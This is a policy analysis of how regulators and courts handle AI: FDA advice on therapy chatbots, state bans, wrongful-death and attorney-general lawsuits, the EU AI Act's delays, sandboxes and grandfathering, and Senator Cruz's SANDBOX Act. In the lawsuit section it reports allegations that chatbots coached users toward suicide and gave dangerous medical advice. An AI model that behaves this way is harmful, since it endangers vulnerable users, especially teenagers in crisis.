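### What the FDA's advisers asked for

In November 2025, the FDA asked its committee about a series of hypothetical products, beginning with a chatbot that a doctor prescribes. The committee's answers became stricter as the products moved toward having no clinician involved.

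| Hypothetical product | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription therapy chatbot for adults with major depression who are not in therapy | Could widen access. Needs better comparisons than a waiting list, a count of missed safety signals, and clinician oversight at first |
| The same chatbot without a prescription, for people with a diagnosis | Only for mild cases, with evidence as good as for supervised use and a reliable check of the diagnosis |
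| A chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression itself | Much riskier. Current systems cannot reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
| A chatbot that does this for several conditions | The highest risk |
| The prescription chatbot for people aged 21 or under | Large trials in young people, strict limits on use and continuous clinician oversight |

Members also wanted companies to watch for changes in performance after each update and to give patients a clear way to report harm.

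Current use of general chatbots most resembles the riskier rows of the table. Users often have no diagnosis and no clinician, they raise several problems at once, and some are teenagers. The committee's advice does not apply to these chatbots, because their makers claim no medical purpose.

By late September 2026 the FDA had issued no guidance on the committee's subject and held no second meeting, according to Moen. In August it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices generally, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency describes the paper on its website as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. MedTech Dive reports that the agency also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental-health devices.

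### State bans and the products they reach

Several states took up the issue before the FDA's committee met, according to Covington (2025), including Illinois, which banned AI therapy in 2025. According to Axios, the new state laws ban apps or services from offering mental-health care or making therapeutic decisions. Utah chose privacy and disclosure rules for mental-health chatbots instead of a ban.

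A ban on chatbot therapy is easiest to enforce against companies that say they offer therapy. The maker of a general assistant can argue that it does not offer therapy, and people in distress can still use the assistant. A ban may therefore remove a product like Therabot and leave people with a chatbot not designed for therapy. It does stop companies from presenting untested software as a therapist, which matters if people trust the title.

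Jacobson told the committee that Therabot continually reminds users that it is a tool and not a person. Tom Maddox, a committee member, doubted that reminders alone could overcome people's tendency to trust a machine, and thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Families and state governments have sued chatbot companies under laws that apply whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), which is based on court dockets.

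The most important ruling came in a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, alleging that its Character.AI app, which lets people talk to invented characters, caused his death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and that the app was not a product under liability law. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also held that the app is a product for claims about its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expresses.

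The parties then settled, and the plaintiffs dropped the case for good on 15 October 2026, three days after the company filed for bankruptcy protection. The ruling is therefore an early decision by one judge that no higher court has reviewed.

In a separate lawsuit over medical licensing, a plaintiff claims that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. If a court agreed, giving advice alone could breach the kind of rule that Utah waived for Doctronic.

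State attorneys general have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and coached people towards suicide (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids*, 2026).

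Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) explains the legal theory that a company may not sell a dangerous product and lie about it. New Mexico used this theory to win $942 million from Meta. The theory also closes part of the gap in device law that lets a company avoid the FDA by not claiming to treat anyone. Every company still tells customers that its product is safe, and a state can challenge that statement. Platformer expects OpenAI to answer that ChatGPT's output is protected speech, that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it, and that it has added strong protections.

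Counting cases cannot settle the second of those defences. About nine people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year without any influence from the chatbot. If the chatbot raised or lowered that rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year. A few dozen lawsuits are consistent with either effect. A court can still decide whether a particular conversation contributed to a particular death, because it can order the company to produce the transcript.

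### What the companies changed

Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November 2025. The announcement came five months after Judge Conway's ruling. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the families, told Bloomberg Government that he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*).

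In December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general asked AI companies for better safety tests, recall procedures and a separation between revenue targets and safety decisions (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger guardrails and parental controls, and it says ChatGPT now directs people in difficulty to real-world help, according to Fortune (2026). The timing suggests that legal pressure had some effect, although the companies might have made some of these changes anyway. No authority required the changes, so a company could reverse them without permission.

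### The case for tolerating it

Many people who consult a chatbot have nobody else to ask. An OpenAI executive quoted by Willison (2026) said that about seven in ten US health messages to ChatGPT arrive outside clinic hours, and that around 600,000 a week come from people who live at least 30 minutes' drive from a hospital. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the FDA's committee that such tools help most when people are receiving no other care. Jacobson added that regulators should judge chatbots against human performance, as they do self-driving cars, rather than perfection.

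The argument depends on what users would have done otherwise. Let *b* be the average improvement that a chatbot gives somebody who would have had no care, *t* the improvement from a human therapist, and *d* the share of users who would have seen a therapist if the chatbot did not exist. Those users lose *t* and gain *b*, so the average change across everyone is

(1 − *d*)*b* + *d*(*b* − *t*) = *b* − *dt*

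The chatbot helps on average if the share of users who would otherwise have gone to a therapist (*d*) is less than the chatbot's benefit divided by the therapist's (*b*/*t*). If, to take invented values, the chatbot gives 2 points of benefit and a therapist gives 6, that share must be below a third. If the chatbot gives only 1 point, it must be below a sixth.

Nobody has good values for either quantity. Therabot's 3.5-point figure came from a supervised chatbot with specialised training, and OpenAI's published survey results show what people asked about but not what care they gave up. An average would also hide unequal care, and it could be positive even if a few users came to severe harm. Committee members warned that underserved people might get a bot while others get a person.

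Two presenters from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed to the committee that the FDA require companies to open an interface through which independent researchers can test a chatbot with simulated patients, including some in crisis, and repeat the tests after every update. This would be a way to find out more without waiting for injuries. The tests use no real conversations, so they do not compromise anyone's privacy. They would also work on general chatbots, but the FDA would first have to decide that it has authority over them.

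## Sandboxes and delays written into AI law: the EU AI Act and the proposed US SANDBOX Act

The European Union settled in advance who has authority over AI by passing one general law, the AI Act, which covers products from hiring software to chatbots. For the interim, lawmakers staged the law's start over several years, required every member state to open a sandbox, and exempted many systems that reach the market before the strictest duties begin. In 2026 they postponed those duties. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz has instead proposed that particular firms could be exempted from existing rules for up to ten years.

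### A staged start, and then a later one

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and puts the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or judging whether somebody will repay a loan. A system can also be high-risk under Annex I, which lists existing product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and mostly applies to AI that the safety of such a product depends on.

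The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this check itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved several of the starting dates.

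| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| A sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

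The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into specific technical steps, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with that duty. The European Commission asked two standards bodies for these documents in May 2023, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the Act.

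Without standards, each firm would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, a problem British financial firms have also complained about to the FCA. But the EU granted the delay so late that it rewarded firms that had not prepared. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the hiring and credit duties were due to start. A company that had spent a year preparing had paid for compliance that its competitors could now put off for 16 months.

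Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give Brussels more time. She considers the high-risk rules excessive and wanted lawmakers to fix them. The amendment does trim the Act for some products. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone, and the Commission can lift requirements that duplicate product law. Raposo's description fits hiring and credit software well, because the duties there are largely the same as before.

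The delay also produces little evidence. The postponed articles include those that define which systems are high-risk, so the Act's duty to report serious incidents with such systems probably applies to nobody until December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to a hiring tool sold in 2026, but its maker does not have to tell the AI authorities how it performs. The EU asked for nothing in return for the delay, whereas Zoox had to report its mileage every month as a condition of its exemption.

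The EU moved faster where it thought the harm was clear. The same amendment bans AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

### How an Article 57 sandbox works

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires each member state to run at least one AI regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Taking part is voluntary for companies. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) divides a company's path through a sandbox into 29 activities in four main stages.

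1. The company applies. Small firms and start-ups get priority and pay nothing for the core service. The system does not have to be high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the Commission must set common rules on who is eligible, how to apply and how a project ends.
2. The company and the authority agree a sandbox plan for a limited period. If the company wants to test on real users, the plan must also cover that testing.
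3. The company develops and tests its system while the authority advises it on what the Act requires. Data protection authorities join in when the system uses personal data. If a serious risk emerges and nobody can mitigate it effectively, the authority can suspend the tests temporarily or for good, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains.
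4. The authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what came of it. The company can use the report as supporting evidence in later audits and assessments.

A sandbox participant that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for infringing the EU AI Act. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can otherwise reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The participant remains liable for any damage its experiment causes to others. If a hospital's triage software wrongly sends a patient home during a test, the patient can sue, even though the regulator will not fine the company.

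The sandbox's protection from fines may matter less than it first appears, because companies use the sandbox before a product goes on the market, and most of the high-risk duties begin only when it does. The high-risk rules for hiring tools also do not apply until December 2027, so until then a company testing one could not be fined for breaking them anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether the authority can also relax the rules. Ahern thinks it cannot, and lists this among the reasons companies may stay away. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues write that an authority may, under certain conditions, let a company put off duties such as documentation or logging. Article 57, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, seems closer to Ahern's view. It requires authorities to use their discretion in support of innovation, but "within the limits of the relevant law". An official can therefore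 read a vague duty leniently but probably cannot cancel a clear one.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox, under a separate testing plan. The 2026 amendment extended this option from the Annex III uses to products such as medical devices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that a firm can't escape the Act by calling a public release a test or a "beta", because the legal definitions of putting a product on the market include giving it away.

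### One sandbox for 27 countries

In May 2026, negotiators agreed to give member states another year to set up sandboxes. Only one of the 27 had a working sandbox at the time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), the latest count available. Nine months earlier, Ahern also found one, in Spain, while five countries were building theirs and four more intended to. Counts vary with the definition of a sandbox. *Unlocking innovation AI regulatory sandboxes across the EU* also lists Denmark's as operational, but that scheme deals mainly with data protection law.

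Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, reports that the experience enabled the Spanish authority, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025 on how to comply with the Act. Officials had worked through the duties with real products before writing general advice, which is how a sandbox is supposed to help firms that never enter it. The FCA did the same with its live testing of AI. But the guidelines don't measure whether the 12 systems treated people well, and 12 is a small sample. If every member state matched Spain, sandboxes would cover 324 systems across the EU.

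An EU-funded project called EUSAiR ran further pilots between October 2025 and June 2026, with room for up to 90 cases, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. In one pilot, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues did the technical testing and fed their results into an official exit report. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), they describe it as an early-stage pilot of their own software.

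Ahern groups the obstacles under capacity, coordination and appeal to companies.

Sandbox capacity is limited because a sandbox needs officials who understand both the law and machine learning and have time to spend on one company. Marcelin adds that countries had to design their schemes before the Commission adopted the common rules. The Commission published a draft of those rules only in December 2025, eight months before the original deadline.

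Coordination is difficult because 27 authorities can read the same article differently. Ahern warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which a company picks the country with the most generous officials and then sells across the single market. Under the Act, the sandboxes are also supposed to supply lessons for revising the law, but regulators can't combine results that use different measures. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues found that existing test tools produce outputs in incompatible formats and focus on different qualities, so two exit reports on similar hiring tools may contain no comparable results.

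Companies may also see little reason to apply. They would have to show a regulator their unfinished product and trust the regulator to keep their secrets, and they would still not get a presumption of conformity. A company can get that presumption without this scrutiny by following a harmonised standard. The sandbox is therefore most useful while standards are missing, but most countries have not opened one yet. When they do, in August 2027, the hiring and credit duties will be four months away. In the UK sandbox, a firm needs nine or ten months from application to the end of its test.

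The 2026 amendment addresses some of this. It lets the Commission give countries technical support and tools, and lets its AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for the systems the Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model.

Who takes part also affects what regulators learn. Legal Theory Blog's *Ganesh, Guridi & Moraes on AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) summarises a study of 16 sandboxes in 13 jurisdictions. All 16 list regulatory learning as an aim, but businesses were the largest group in every programme that published its participants, including those open to other organisations. Officials running a sandbox full of companies will learn which rules companies find hard to follow. They are less likely to learn how a charity or a public hospital uses the same system, or how the system affects the people it judges.

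### Two identical hiring tools, a month apart

Article 111 of the Act grandfathers high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, exempting them unless their design later changes significantly. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendment, the date that counts is when the first unit of a given type and model went on sale, so later copies are also exempt and need no further certification.

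Suppose two companies build the same program for ranking job applications, using the same code and data. The first sells Tool A to an employer on 15 November 2027, and the second sells Tool B on 15 December 2027. The Annex III duties begin on 2 December 2027.

Before first selling Tool B, its maker must assess the tool's risks, examine its data for bias, write the technical documentation, build in human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The maker of Tool A has none of these duties, even if it is still selling the tool to new customers in 2030 or 2035, and an employer that buys Tool A then is also exempt from the Act's duties on users of high-risk systems. If both tools rejected an applicant for the same reason, the AI Act would protect the applicant only against Tool B's decision.

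The exemption does not cover the Act's bans, which apply to every system, whatever its age. If Tool A is intended for public authorities, its maker and those authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Private employers have no such deadline.

Postponing the duties enlarged the exempt group, because the cut-off for exemption moved with the start date. Suppose that 50 new hiring tools reach the European market each month. Tools launched after the original date of 2 August 2026 would have had to comply, but the 16-month delay exempts another 800 of them (16 × 50). Firms also have a reason to launch before the new date. If those planning to launch in the three months after it do so, another 150 tools become exempt, bringing the increase to 950.

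Software changes more often than most products, so the exemption may not last long. Upstart released nine major versions of its lending model in six years, and a hiring tool that changed as much would probably lose the exemption early. Deciding what counts as a significant change is difficult. A new user interface presumably does not count, while replacing the model probably does. Retraining the same model on last year's applications could be judged either way, and the maker would be the first to decide.

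Grandfathering can also discourage a company from improving a tool when the change would trigger full compliance and be worth less than compliance costs. Suppose Tool A unfairly marks down people who have taken a career break. Fixing this would bring its maker €50,000 in extra sales but would count as a significant change, requiring full compliance at a cost of €200,000. The maker would lose €150,000 by making the tool fairer, so it would leave the fault alone unless a discrimination lawsuit would cost it more.

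Some form of exemption is defensible. Without one, firms that sold a lawful product would have to withdraw or rebuild it, and thousands of them would need advice and assessments at once from authorities that barely exist. The FDA made a similar concession for the 80,000 laboratory tests already in use.

The same amendment was less generous to AI that generates images, audio, video or text. Companies must mark the output of these systems so that software can detect it as artificial, and generators on the market before 2 August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to comply. Hiring tools for private employers, by contrast, received an exemption with no end date. Even while postponing the high-risk duties because standards were late, the EU could have required Tool A to comply by 2030, as it does for tools meant for public authorities.

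### Senator Cruz's waivers

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. The bill went to his committee and was still a proposal in September 2026.

Under the bill as Cruz introduced it, a company that develops or uses AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that stand in the way of its product. The company would have to explain how it would limit risks to health, safety and consumers. The agency responsible for each rule would review the request. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the White House office, whose director could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

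Cruz and his supporters argue that agencies wrote many of their rules before modern AI existed, that rewriting them takes years, and that American firms lose ground to Chinese ones in the meantime. They add that a waiver is temporary and conditional, that the company must still obey every law the waiver doesn't cover, and that Congress could use the results to decide which rules to change.

NHTSA's foot-brake rule gives this argument some support because it still applies to cars that no human will drive. A company that works across several fields also has to approach each agency separately, under different statutes, and some agencies have little or no power to grant a waiver.

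The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* and regards the promotion of innovation as a guise. Waivers have precedents, since NHTSA has granted exemptions for decades. It is newer and more worrying that a White House office could grant them over the objection of the agency that knows the risk.

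On its face, the bill would let Tesla, for example, ask the White House to waive the foot-brake rule for its Cybercab. If NHTSA refused because it doubted the car's safety, the director could grant the waiver anyway. The director's office advises the president on science policy and has no test track, whereas NHTSA has engineers who inspect cars. The bill also does not appear to carry over the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that Zoox accepted, so the waiver's written terms would have to set any limit.

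The ten-year limit also weakens the claim that waivers are temporary. Utah's agreements last at most three years, including both extensions. After ten years, a successful product could be entrenched. The office can end a waiver at each two-year renewal, but this is a real check only if it has evidence and is willing to refuse. Only companies can appeal its decisions, which favors approval.

These objections concern who decides on waivers and how long they last, so Congress could meet them and still keep the sandbox. It could leave the final decision with the agency, cap the number of people exposed, and require published results before any renewal.

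### Supervised testing or waived rules

In an EU sandbox, a company tests its product under official supervision in order to meet the rules, and the protection ends before ordinary sales begin. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let a company sell its product without meeting the waived rules while the waiver lasts. The UK's scheme falls between the two, since the FCA can waive some of its own rules for a test.

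Supervision is safer for the public than a waiver, but officials learn less from it. A test inside the rules can show that a duty is unclear or expensive, as Spain's pilot may have done, but not what would happen without the duty, because every participant is trying to meet it. For example, if all the hiring tools in a sandbox have human review of every automated rejection, officials can't learn whether that review prevents unfair decisions. They could learn this by waiving the requirement for half of the tools and taking the same measurements for all of them.

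That is the best argument for waivers, but it holds only if someone compares results with and without the rule. If one eager company gets a waiver and reports on itself, we learn little about the rule. The companies most likely to win waivers may also be the most careful, so their good record would not prove that the rule is unnecessary for everyone else. Assigning waivers at random would solve this, but a company that needs one to run its business is unlikely to accept a lottery.

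Small supervised tests, like those in the FCA's sandbox, also miss rare harms. A ten-year waiver could reach enough people to reveal these harms, but only if some people are harmed. A waiver could start small and expand when the results justify it, as Utah attempts to do with its phases.

Europe may end up using both approaches. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a Council Recommendation on sandboxes that covers much more than AI. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the common principles on 4 December, and these allow sandboxes to include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). A recommendation is not binding and cannot change the AI Act. A company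 testing a new kind of battery might therefore get an exemption from a national rule, while one testing hiring software in the same country would get advice, protection from fines and an exit report.
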